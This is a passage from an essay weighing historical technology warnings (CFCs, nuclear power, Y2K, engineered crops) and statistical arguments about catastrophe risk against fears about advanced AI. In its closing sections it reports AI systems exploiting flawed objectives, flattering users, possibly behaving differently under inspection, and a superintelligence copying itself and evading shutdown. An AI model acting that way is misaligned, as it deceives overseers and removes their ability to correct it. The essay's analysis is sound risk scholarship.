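| Small leaks and operator errors can melt a reactor core (1975) | Three Mile Island (1979) | Missed harm: foreseen, but regulators did too little | About 4 years, after the accident | Reactor lost, little harm to the public |
| Saccharin may cause cancer in people (1977) | The danger seems confined to rats | False alarm | 23 years | Yes, Congress dropped the label |
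| Federal databases will attract thieves (1981) | Theft of 21.5 million people's records, disclosed in 2015 | Correct warning | Still incomplete | No |
| Insects will become resistant to Bt crops (1990s) | Resistance came later where refuges were plentiful | Partly averted harm | Refuge rules came with the crops | Rarely |
| Weeds are unlikely to resist glyphosate widely (1997) | About 60 species have resistant populations | Missed harm: sellers did not foresee it, farmers ignored those who did | Still incomplete | Rarely |
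| Bt maize pollen threatens monarch butterflies (1999) | Negligible effect on the population | False alarm | 2 years | Little to reverse |
| AI systems will exploit flawed objectives (2016) | Leading models do so | Correct warning | Still incomplete | Depends on the damage |
| People may misuse GPT-2 on a large scale (2019) | Little known misuse | False alarm | 9 months | Yes, OpenAI released the model |

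People corrected most of the false alarms within a few years and could usually undo the precautions. The worst health harms took much longer to correct, and the victims did not recover. But this comparison probably makes false alarms look easier to correct than they are. A ban can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would show it was a mistake, so the comparison may leave out false alarms that nobody corrected.

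### The kind of harm and its size

Assessors more often got the kind of harm right than its size. They raised and then lowered their estimates of ozone loss from CFCs, but always expected some loss. Rasmussen's team identified small leaks and power failures as possible causes of a core melt, yet its largest estimate of property damage was about a third of what Fukushima cost. The officials who expected corn blight to return in 1971 also misjudged the size of the harm.

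Several cases do not fit. Nobody in 1898 predicted the cancers from asbestos, and the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI left out fake sexual videos. The biologists of 1974 feared a kind of harm that ordinary laboratory work did not cause. The ozone hole fits only partly. Molina and Rowland had named the right chemical and harm, but modellers failed to predict where the hole would form and by what mechanism.

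Part of this pattern also arises because the kind of harm is easier to predict than its size, since the prediction can be less precise. "CFCs will reduce ozone" is correct whether the loss is 1 per cent or 60, while an estimate of 7.5 per cent is wrong in nearly all of those cases. Regulators can decide what to monitor if they know the kind of harm, but they also need to know its size to decide how much a precaution is worth.

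### Direct and indirect effects

Assessors may foresee indirect effects less well than direct ones, but Wise's scored predictions support this view better than these cases do. Some cases fit. Assessors of engineered crops studied pollen while farmers' new spraying habits killed milkweed, and Hinton did not allow for the extra scans doctors would order once imaging became cheaper. But OTA's staff described a similar effect for office computers quite well, and several of the worst missed effects were direct, including lead's effect on children's brains and chlorine's reactions on cloud particles.

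The cases may understate how often assessors miss indirect effects. These effects are harder to trace afterwards, and a harm that nobody can trace to a technology will not be counted as one that assessors missed. Doctors can find asbestos fibres in a lung, but Pool's group could not establish whether the telephone had made people lonelier.

### How wide the stated ranges were

Most assessors gave no range, and those who did usually made it too narrow, as in the 1975 aircraft assessment. Kahn and Wiener were similarly overconfident about their list of innovations.

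The Y2K bug is a more extreme example. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and experts feared the computers would fail when "99" became "00". According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into equipment to fail. Analysis of tests in the last months of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower.

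The two ranges that held up, from Rasmussen's team for the frequency of core melts and from the 1976 panel for ozone loss from CFCs, were both wide. Narrower ranges tended to fail because assessors calculated them from uncertainty in the quantities they knew about, which left out anything missing from their models.

### Promised benefits

Promoters overstated benefits in many of the same cases. American nuclear power is the clearest example, and utilities were delaying and cancelling reactors before any accident could have frightened them. Hansen and Tickner report that by September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more and cancelled a few. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122. The main causes were high borrowing costs and slower growth in demand.

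Engineered crops also delivered less variety than their developers had hoped. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found that most of the traits and varieties scientists had developed were not in commercial production. Only insect resistance and herbicide resistance were in wide use, although crops with one or both covered about 12 per cent of the world's planted cropland in 2015. The academies give scientific, economic, social and regulatory reasons for this, so it is hard to say how many of the other traits could have worked if regulators and buyers had accepted them.

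Other benefits arrived as promised. Bacteria made human insulin within a few years of Asilomar, leaded petrol stopped engine knock, and CFCs made home refrigerators safer. The last two also show that people can predict a benefit correctly and still miss a harm. The cases in this section show that optimists exaggerate as well as pessimists. It is unclear whether promoters overpromised benefits as readily as critics overpredicted harms, because that would require counting both for the same set of technologies.

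### Who had a stake

People selling or promoting a technology mostly gave reassuring accounts of its risks. Ethyl did so about lead, Monsanto's scientists about resistant weeds, and CFC manufacturers about ozone. Hansen and Tickner cite an explanation from the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette that does not require dishonesty: assessors cannot identify every hazard, and they usually treat the ones they miss as having no risk.

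Public agencies can have similar reasons to play down a danger. Hansen and Tickner also cite David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden, who pointed out that once an agency acknowledges a harmful effect, the public will expect it to act and may ask why it did not act sooner.

There are exceptions. Berg and his colleagues called for limits on their own experiments, and OpenAI held back its own model. The agency that Rasmussen's team worked for wanted reassurance, but the team gave it some unwelcome results.

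Having a stake in a decision can also lead people to overstate a danger. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2004) describes the incentives of managers deciding how to handle the bug. Those who suggested waiting and repairing whatever broke would get little credit for saving money but could face blame and lawsuits if a system failed, while those who ordered a full repair could claim success when nothing happened. Consultants also profited from the repairs, though Quiggin thinks they amplified an existing fear rather than created it. The pattern holds fairly well for people selling a technology, but people who sell a remedy, or who would be blamed for a disaster, have reasons to exaggerate the danger.

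### The logic of averted harms

A warning usually means that harm will follow unless people do something. If they act and the harm does not occur, the warning may still have been right, and the outcome doesn't show that the technology would have been safe if left alone. Refrigerators, for example, turned out fine partly because manufacturers stopped filling them with CFCs.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the treaty and found large ozone losses without assuming rapid growth in CFC production. Production had grown by 12 to 17 per cent a year before 1974, at least four times the rate used in the simulation. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and the paper cites an estimate that unchecked growth of 3 to 7 per cent a year would have added 0.8 to 1.6 watts of heating per square metre by 2010. Carbon dioxide contributed about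 1.8 watts at the time. The ozone treaty therefore also averted a good deal of warming, though that was not its main purpose.

The absence of harm after a precaution is weak evidence about whether the hazard was real. Suppose a regulator thinks a hazard is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and takes a precaution that would prevent a real harm nine times in ten. If no harm follows, the chance that the hazard is real falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent (0.9 / 1.9), because this outcome was certain if the hazard was imaginary and 90 per cent likely if it was real. If the regulator had done nothing, and a real hazard would certainly have caused harm, the same outcome would have proved the hazard imaginary.

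Precautions make both optimists' and pessimists' tallies unreliable. In a hypothetical set of ten feared technologies, two did harm and eight did not, but people took precautions against six of those eight. An optimist would count eight safe technologies, while a pessimist would add six averted harms to the two that occurred and count eight dangerous ones. The number that would have done harm without precautions could be anything from two to eight. Only the two harmless technologies that people took no precautions against are clear false alarms.

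### Places and periods that did not act

Comparisons with places or periods without precautions can narrow that range. For example, the epidemics feared from recombinant DNA work still did not occur after 1980, when scientists had dropped most of their precautions.

Scientists predicted that insects would evolve resistance to Bt crops more slowly on farms that had both refuges and plants with a high dose of the toxin. The National Academies found that resistance did evolve slowly in the United States where farmers followed rules requiring both. Resistance appeared on farms in the United States and elsewhere that lacked one or the other. In India, pink bollworms resistant to two Bt toxins are widespread in cotton. This was not a controlled experiment, because farms also differ in their pests and climate.

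The Y2K bug is harder to judge. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on fixing it, and worldwide estimates run to $500 billion. Few serious failures followed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the effort had been necessary and the crisis averted. Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted, because places that did little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, and many small American businesses made few preparations.

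The Senate committee's view can be checked against its own earlier warnings. The Los Angeles Times article *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported in September 1999 that the committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries. None of them had a major disruption.

The committee later called this "somewhat surprising". It suggested that it had known little about how far other countries depended on computers, and that some of them had made quick repairs in the last two months by learning from countries that had started earlier. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many organisations abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Quiggin replies that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that if late starters could copy other countries'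 repairs cheaply, Australia could have done the same. Unreported failures don't support the committee's case much, since a failure that an organisation could hide was probably small enough to repair after it happened.

Quiggin's comparison still cannot show what would have happened if nobody had acted. Software companies sold corrected programs around the world, so Italian firms benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Thomas (2017), who led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte and later audited the programme at Britain's air traffic control service, maintains that the consequences would have been much worse without the repairs. He knew the systems at first hand, but he had also sold Y2K services. Quiggin had a position to defend too, because he had publicly doubted the threat in 1999.

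Most likely, Y2K repairs to important older systems averted some real failures, but the predictions of general breakdown were a false alarm. A proper evaluation might have settled how much of the money was well spent, but Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* found that no government, private or academic body had studied the question since the Senate committee's report.

Comparisons of this kind also need to cover enough time for the harm to appear. Morgenstern (2014) concluded that even without the ozone treaty, skin cancer would have increased only slightly by 2030, because the disease takes decades to develop and ultraviolet radiation would have risen only modestly at first. The large increase would have come towards the end of the century, so someone checking cancer rates in 2030 could easily have concluded that the warnings about CFCs were exaggerated.

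### What well-documented cases leave out

The cases cannot show how often warnings come true. They are well documented largely because people argued about them, investigated them or went to court, so the sample leaves out harmless technologies that nobody feared and harms that nobody traced. Grandjean's *Science for precautionary decision-making* finds that academic research on environmental hazards also concentrates on a narrow set of familiar ones. The table has four false alarms and five missed harms, but adding or removing a few well-known cases would change that ratio.

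The cases are not independent either. Midgley developed both leaded petrol and CFCs, and scientists discovered the danger from CFCs partly because they had been studying supersonic aircraft. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain, so the patterns may partly reflect how those two countries regulate technology.

A better sample would start with warnings collected before their outcomes were clear. Allan Mazur came closer to this by analysing 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He looked for features visible from the start that could separate true warnings from false ones, such as the source of the alarm and the biases of its main sponsors. According to his project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, he planned to use an existing collection of more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973. Using such a collection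 reduces the risk of choosing cases by how they turned out, although a warning still had to attract public attention to be included.

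## What a record without catastrophe can show

Well-documented cases cannot show how often warnings come true, but defenders of the argument from past technologies can point out that civilisation has survived every technology so far. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the disasters people have expected from industrial technology, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

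"Turned out fine" can mean that past fears were exaggerated, that past technologies did more good than harm, or that no technology has destroyed civilisation. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each.

### Exaggerated fears and net benefits

To learn whether past fears were exaggerated, researchers have to check how accurate old warnings were and allow for those that people acted on. Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 cases is the best-known attempt, and its share of false alarms ranges from 5 to 68 per cent depending on how a false alarm is defined. Lists of failed predictions are weaker evidence because they typically include critics who feared trains and printing presses but omit people whose warnings proved correct, such as those who distrusted hydrogen airships.

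The essay *Memetic Judo #1* treats the failure of past doomsday predictions as valid but weak evidence against new ones, partly because humanity can go extinct only once. Anyone alive to check will find that every past prediction of extinction failed, however good the reasons for it were.

These predictions also vary in quality. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replies to Ryan Briggs, who included predictions that gods would end or overturn the world. Will Petillo, who wrote part of *Memetic Judo #1*, sets religious prophecies aside and lists only dangers that many relevant experts took seriously, of which he gives four. He calls mass starvation from overpopulation a false prediction, and thinks ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war were real dangers that people have at least partly averted. His list can't supply a base rate, because he wrote it from memory and ozone loss might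 not have ended civilisation.

The claim that technology has done more good than harm has much better support. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls technology's cumulative effect "overwhelmingly positive", though he worries about future inventions. He cites the roughly thousandfold growth of the world's population over ten thousand years, and the rise in incomes and life expectancy over the last two centuries. The claim concerns technology's total effect, so the harm done by leaded petrol and asbestos does not refute it.

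A good total is weak evidence about rare disasters, though. In a game where each round has a 99 per cent chance of paying $1 and a 1 per cent chance of costing $1,000, players lose about $9 a round on average. But 37 per cent of people who play 100 rounds will win every time and leave with $100. They would be wrong to conclude from their winnings that the game is safe.

### No catastrophe in N technologies

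Of the three claims, only the claim that no technology has destroyed civilisation gives a direct estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose each of *N* technologies independently has the same chance *p* of destroying civilisation. The chance that civilisation survives all of them is then (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Statisticians often report a 95 per cent upper bound, which here is the risk at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time. A higher risk would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or roughly 3/*N* when *N* is large.

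Laplace's rule gives a single estimate, 1/(*N* + 2), instead of a bound. It first treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then averages them, giving more weight to values that make a clean record more likely.

| Technologies without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk from each | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3% |
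| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Ten cases without a catastrophe are compatible with a one in four chance that the next technology destroys civilisation. A hundred are much more reassuring, but even a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone alive would mean an expected loss of about 80 million lives.

### Independence and comparability

The calculation assumes *N* independent trials, but technologies often share whatever kept them safe. During the Cold War, for example, the same governments avoided large-scale use of both nuclear and biological weapons, probably in part because they feared retaliation. Those two good outcomes are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. The record also reflects the precautions people took, so it measures the risk of technologies with those precautions, not without them.

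Comparability means that each technology had about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as the new one. A count of 1,000 past technologies can include many, such as bicycles, zips and ballpoint pens, that could not have destroyed civilisation. Suppose 998 of 1,000 inventions are harmless and the other two each have a 30 per cent chance of ending civilisation. The chance of no catastrophe is 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), and the average risk per invention is 0.06 per cent. Although correct, this average would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to build one of the two dangerous inventions.

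Few technologies can kill on a global scale, and nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the clearest examples. If we count only those two, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is 78 per cent, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence of safety. Both cases are also unfinished, since the weapons still exist and the tools for altering pathogens are getting cheaper.

The most destructive technology available has also become more powerful over time. *Memetic Judo #1* credits Connor Leahy with the idea of a growing "blast radius", from clubs and swords to a TNT factory that can destroy a city block and a nuclear arsenal that can destroy many cities. If the trend continues, someone's mistake could eventually affect the whole planet. Like the argument from the clean record, this extrapolates from the past, but it supports the opposite conclusion. It does not show when,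 or whether, this will happen, but it is a good reason not to treat a medieval invention and a modern one as equal tests of whether technology causes catastrophe.

The count of catastrophes also depends on whether we include societies harmed by technology that others invented. Bostrom thinks that no human civilisation has destroyed itself with its own inventions, but that several have fallen to inventions made elsewhere. He gives the example of the ships and weapons that Europeans took to the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

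### Priors from several reference classes

No single reference class is clearly right, so Freitas-Groff (2023) used several in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. These estimates, meant as priors to start from before considering detailed arguments, ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

For one class, past inventions, Freitas-Groff went through a historical timeline and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. His figures imply 81 such inventions, or nine if similar ones are grouped together. He also took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks and used it to estimate that about seven past technologies would have seemed that dangerous.

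Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule that puts more initial weight on risks near 0 and 100 per cent. For *N* inventions without a catastrophe, it estimates the risk as 1/(2*N* + 2), which is 0.6 per cent for 81 inventions, 5 per cent for nine and 6.3 per cent for seven. Laplace's own rule would give nearly double, because with no catastrophes in the data the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption. His upper bounds, at the stricter 99 per cent level, run from 5.5 per cent for 81 inventions to 49 per cent for seven, so the record is much less reassuring once similar inventions are grouped together.

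| Reference class | What he counted | Average risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and similar dangers | 0.005% |
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | No extinctions among 7, 9 or 81 inventions | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
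| Defective products | Recalls and safety problems in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |

Small choices within a reference class could matter as much as the choice of class. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50 per cent risk to a species that meets a more intelligent one, if humans are the only case counted. Averaged over the eight species of great ape, the risk is about 6 per cent, because Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaged over some 450 primate species, it is 0.1 per cent.

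He then combined the classes, weighting newly capable species most heavily and known extinction threats second. The ordinary weighted average was about 4 per cent. The geometric mean, which very low estimates pull down much further, was about 0.03 per cent.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and thinks the figure from past inventions is probably too high, because it ignores other evidence, such as how long humans have already survived. Critics of this kind of forecasting complain that opposing sides can simply cite different reference classes. He replies that it is still useful to see which classes someone has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. That seems right, and here the high figures depend mostly on treating advanced AI like a new species. If AI is more like an asteroid or a car, the risk looks far smaller.

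### Observer selection

None of these calculations accounts for the fact that only survivors can look back at the clean record. If civilisations on 1,000 planets each invented ten dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 20 per cent chance of destroying its inventors, about 107 civilisations would survive all ten. The only historians left would be on those planets, and they would all find a perfect safety record. If the risk were 1 per cent, about 904 civilisations would survive, and their historians would find the same record. Historians may therefore seem unable to learn anything about the risk from a perfect record.

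Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes people underestimate the risk of natural disasters. In their simplest model, *P* is the chance of a disaster in some period and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people, the share that had the disaster is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, that share is 1 in 11. Survivors would therefore see signs of the disaster 5.5 times less often than it happens.

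The gap is larger for deadlier disasters. If a disaster would leave no survivors at all, Ćirković and colleagues conclude, the historical record is worthless for estimating how likely it is.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider could change the structure of empty space and destroy the Earth. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that natural cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon with far more energy for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other outcome. They prefer an argument by Max Tegmark and Bostrom based on the Earth's age. If such events often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that the natural rate is below one in a billion per year, so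 colliders still look safe.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the correction is a mistake. Although survivors can't observe their own extinction, their survival is evidence that the risk is low. In the example of the planets, suppose that 1,000 have the high risk and 1,000 have the low risk. About 89 per cent of the surviving civilisations (904 of 1,011) are then on low-risk planets, so a historian with a perfect record has good reason to think the technologies there were fairly safe.

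Thomas compares two studies of people who lived to 100 on a Mediterranean diet. If the researcher sought out centenarians, their survival is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found some whether or not the diet helped. But if the researcher picked people at random when they were young and they all reached 100, their survival is strong evidence. The dispute is about which study humanity's history resembles.

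Thomas argues that it resembles the second by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence never depended on what happened there. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so it would reasonably treat the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. A person on Earth who knows the same facts has the same evidence, so they should reach the same conclusion.

The figure of 5.5 can be misleading. Suppose geologists find one giant eruption in eleven periods, and each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. They compare two possible rates, one eruption every two periods and one every eleven.

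- Humanity survives eleven periods only 0.14 per cent of the time at the high rate, but 39 per cent of the time at the low rate. Survival therefore favours the low rate by about 280 to 1.
- Among the worlds that survive, exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the high rate. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 70 to 1.

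The observed frequency is therefore a fair guide. The more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* gives the same result. Suppose four disasters could have happened, two did, and humanity survived both. If all values of the two unknown probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the average estimate for the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent, the same as for a coin that landed heads twice in four tosses.

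Toby Crisford had also argued against the effect in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, though he described himself as extremely uncertain. When Rose (2024) posted Thomas's paper for discussion, a commenter named Trammell checked a simple case under the two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. In this case, the yearly risk of extinction is either 50 or 10 per cent, with equal probability, and the world lasts at most two years. Under both theories, someone alive in the second year should lower the probability of the high risk from 50 to 36 per cent, just as they would for an event, such as rain, that doesn't affect whether anyone is alive to observe it.

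Lukas Finnveden replied that if two planets share the same unknown risk, one of the theories gives 38.5 per cent instead, so some difference remains. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a weaker version of the effect might hold if one accepts strange assumptions about which observers to count. Trammell doubted that anyone had defended the necessary assumptions. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) tries to derive the correct calculation for such problems from basic probability theory.

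Thomas seems to have the better argument. If he is right, observer selection is no reason to raise the estimates for past technologies. In any case, Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards and thought that little could be learned from deep history about man-made ones. The small number of comparable technologies is a much larger problem for the argument from past technologies than observer selection is.

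### Near misses

People can study disasters that nearly happened as well as those that did. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago may have reduced the human population to around 1,000, although scientists dispute this. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

Suppose there were ten such nuclear incidents in the 80 years after 1945. None led to nuclear war, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of doing so. With one incident every eight years, the risk of war is about 1 per cent a year. Treating the 80 years without nuclear war as 80 trials gives almost the same answer, 1 in 82. A count of near misses therefore does not by itself show that the risk is higher. More near misses mean that dangerous incidents happen more often, but also that more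 of them have passed without nuclear war.

The details of each incident are more informative than the count. Optimists and pessimists can agree on the number of incidents and still disagree about how likely each was to lead to war. If investigators found that a typical incident had a 20 per cent chance of leading to war, the yearly risk would be 2.5 per cent, and the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been only 11 per cent. If they found several independent safeguards that would each have stopped a launch, the risk would be much lower.

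In some near misses, people avoided catastrophe because they happened to choose the less harmful option. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, the world might have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists understood the cause. Manufacturers chose chlorine for reasons unrelated to the ozone layer, so this part of the good outcome was luck.

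### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom thinks luck, rather than careful policy, explains why no invention has destroyed civilisation: "We have just been lucky." He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one.

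Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imagined world, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would have found it. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, and a few people would still have destroyed cities. Nobody knew in 1933 that bombs would be hard to make, so people did not avoid this outcome by choice.

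Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (the Second World War killed about 3 per cent) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

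Critics can object that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, since people were lucky to avoid a black ball only if the urn contains one. The story about easy bombs shows that such a technology is imaginable, but physics did not allow that one and may not allow any. Bostrom partly accepts this, calling the hypothesis an open question and claiming only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* grants that black balls exist but rejects Bostrom's remedy of worldwide surveillance.

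The clean record can't settle the disagreement, because how strongly it counts against black balls depends on how common they would be if there were any. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent credence that the urn has none, and then sees 100 comparable technologies without a catastrophe. If the alternative is that one ball in ten is black, they should now be almost certain that there are none. If it is one in 100, their confidence should rise to 73 per cent. If it is one in 1,000, their confidence should rise only to about 52 per cent, and they should still see a chance of about 30 per cent of a black ball among the next 1,000 inventions.

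## Whether advanced AI resembles past technologies

Draws from Bostrom's urn say something about the next technology only if it is comparable with the earlier ones. Defenders of the argument from past technologies think advanced AI is comparable. Critics propose four differences:

- AI systems may pursue goals and hide their failures.
- They may improve faster than people can correct mistakes.
- The harm they do may be impossible to undo.
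- The companies building them warn that they are dangerous.

### The defenders' case

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and that fear of AI is the latest. He accepted that many technologies have done harm, but argued that a panic inflates reasonable concerns until people can no longer deal with them sensibly.

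Others have collected evidence for this pattern. Feifer (2018) spent years studying old fears with a collaborator and found that the record of such warnings "is not strong", though he acknowledged that the current ones might be justified. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes a writer who urged the Doge of Venice to act against the printing press, partly because young girls might read Ovid.

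Andreessen is right that fear by itself is poor evidence. Suppose people panic about 95 per cent of dangerous technologies and 90 per cent of harmless ones. A panic would then raise the odds that a technology is dangerous by a factor of only 1.06 (0.95 / 0.90). But panic isn't evidence of safety either, so finding out whether AI is dangerous still requires examining AI itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also examined the election fakes of 2024, make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. A better model can be released suddenly, but someone still has to build a useful product from it, and a hospital that buys the product has to test it, train staff and change its procedures. One of their examples is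 a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that harm comes from using AI rather than from developing it, so slow adoption makes AI safer by giving companies, courts and regulators time to notice problems and respond. It also argues that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals.

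People can hold this view and still think past fears were reasonable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call the social effects of powerful technologies unpredictable. Chatbots that flatter their users, sometimes to the point of feeding delusions, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. Like Collingridge, Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions that can cope with surprises.

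They have since paid more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

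The short essay *But AI is Different* (2026) argues against the claim that history does not apply to AI. For example, when someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the reply is that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When someone names an obstacle to AI's power, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around it. The essay concludes that no evidence about present systems can count against the fear of superintelligence, which would explain why people who know the same facts put the risk as low as 1 per cent or as high as 50.

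The writer also points out that scholars still disagree about the causes of well-documented events, such as the end of slavery, and so should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented system. An AI agent that posts as Luci replied that if nobody can show that AI differs from past technologies, nobody can show that it resembles them either. Another commenter thought history was a good guide to how quickly AI will spread, but not to whether it could do all intellectual work, since nobody had a comparable reason to expect that of electricity or television.

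### The critics' case

Lists of failed fears are a biased sample. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno Optimism* (2019) quotes the first episode of the podcast Pessimists Archive: "We all know how the phone, the bicycle, and the novel turned out." The producers picked things that people love. A podcast about leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs would give listeners the opposite impression. If people had feared 100 technologies and been right about half of them, each podcast would have enough material for fifty episodes.

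Most fears about past technologies were much smaller than the fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Some Victorian doctors, for example, thought that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad.

*The Doomers Were Right* (2025) questions whether the famous fears were wrong. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and revolutionaries did meet in coffee houses. Socrates worried that books would weaken people's memories, and few people now recite epic poems. The essay considers these changes worth it, but adds that this is a judgement by people with modern values, and that the ancients might have thought our lives impoverished.

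Some of the examples are weak. It is far from certain that television destroyed people's ability to read complex books, and someone who predicted that coffee houses would cause the collapse of society was mostly wrong if they only helped bring down a few governments. But the main point is sound, and it means that some fears on the defenders' lists were correct predictions of changes that later generations came to like. That could not happen with extinction, because there would be no later generations.

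A different objection starts from the defenders' comparison. According to *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, the agricultural and industrial revolutions did immense harm that lasted for generations. So even if AI is a normal technology and turns out well in the end, it could still make life worse for many people now alive.

Defenders often add that people will have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. On this view, people can prevent the catastrophe by intervening at any of these points.

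Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could still intervene once a superintelligence existed. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone turned it off. This reasoning deserves some of the suspicion expressed in *But AI is Different*, because they assume that a clever enough system would succeed at whatever it tried.

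Their doubts about stopping earlier have better support. Developers would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before building it, even though new abilities often surprise them. Their competitors would also have to agree not to build it. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

### Goals and hidden failures

A system that pursues goals may behave differently when engineers inspect it, a problem they don't have with bridges. Attempts to control something can fail even if it has no wants. Weeds, for example, evolved resistance to glyphosate in a way that Monsanto's scientists had thought unlikely. Andreessen dismissed the worry about controlling AI because AI is not alive and does not want anything, but that is not enough to rule the problem out.

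People have designed older machines to hide failures too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. A system that learned to do this without instructions would be new.

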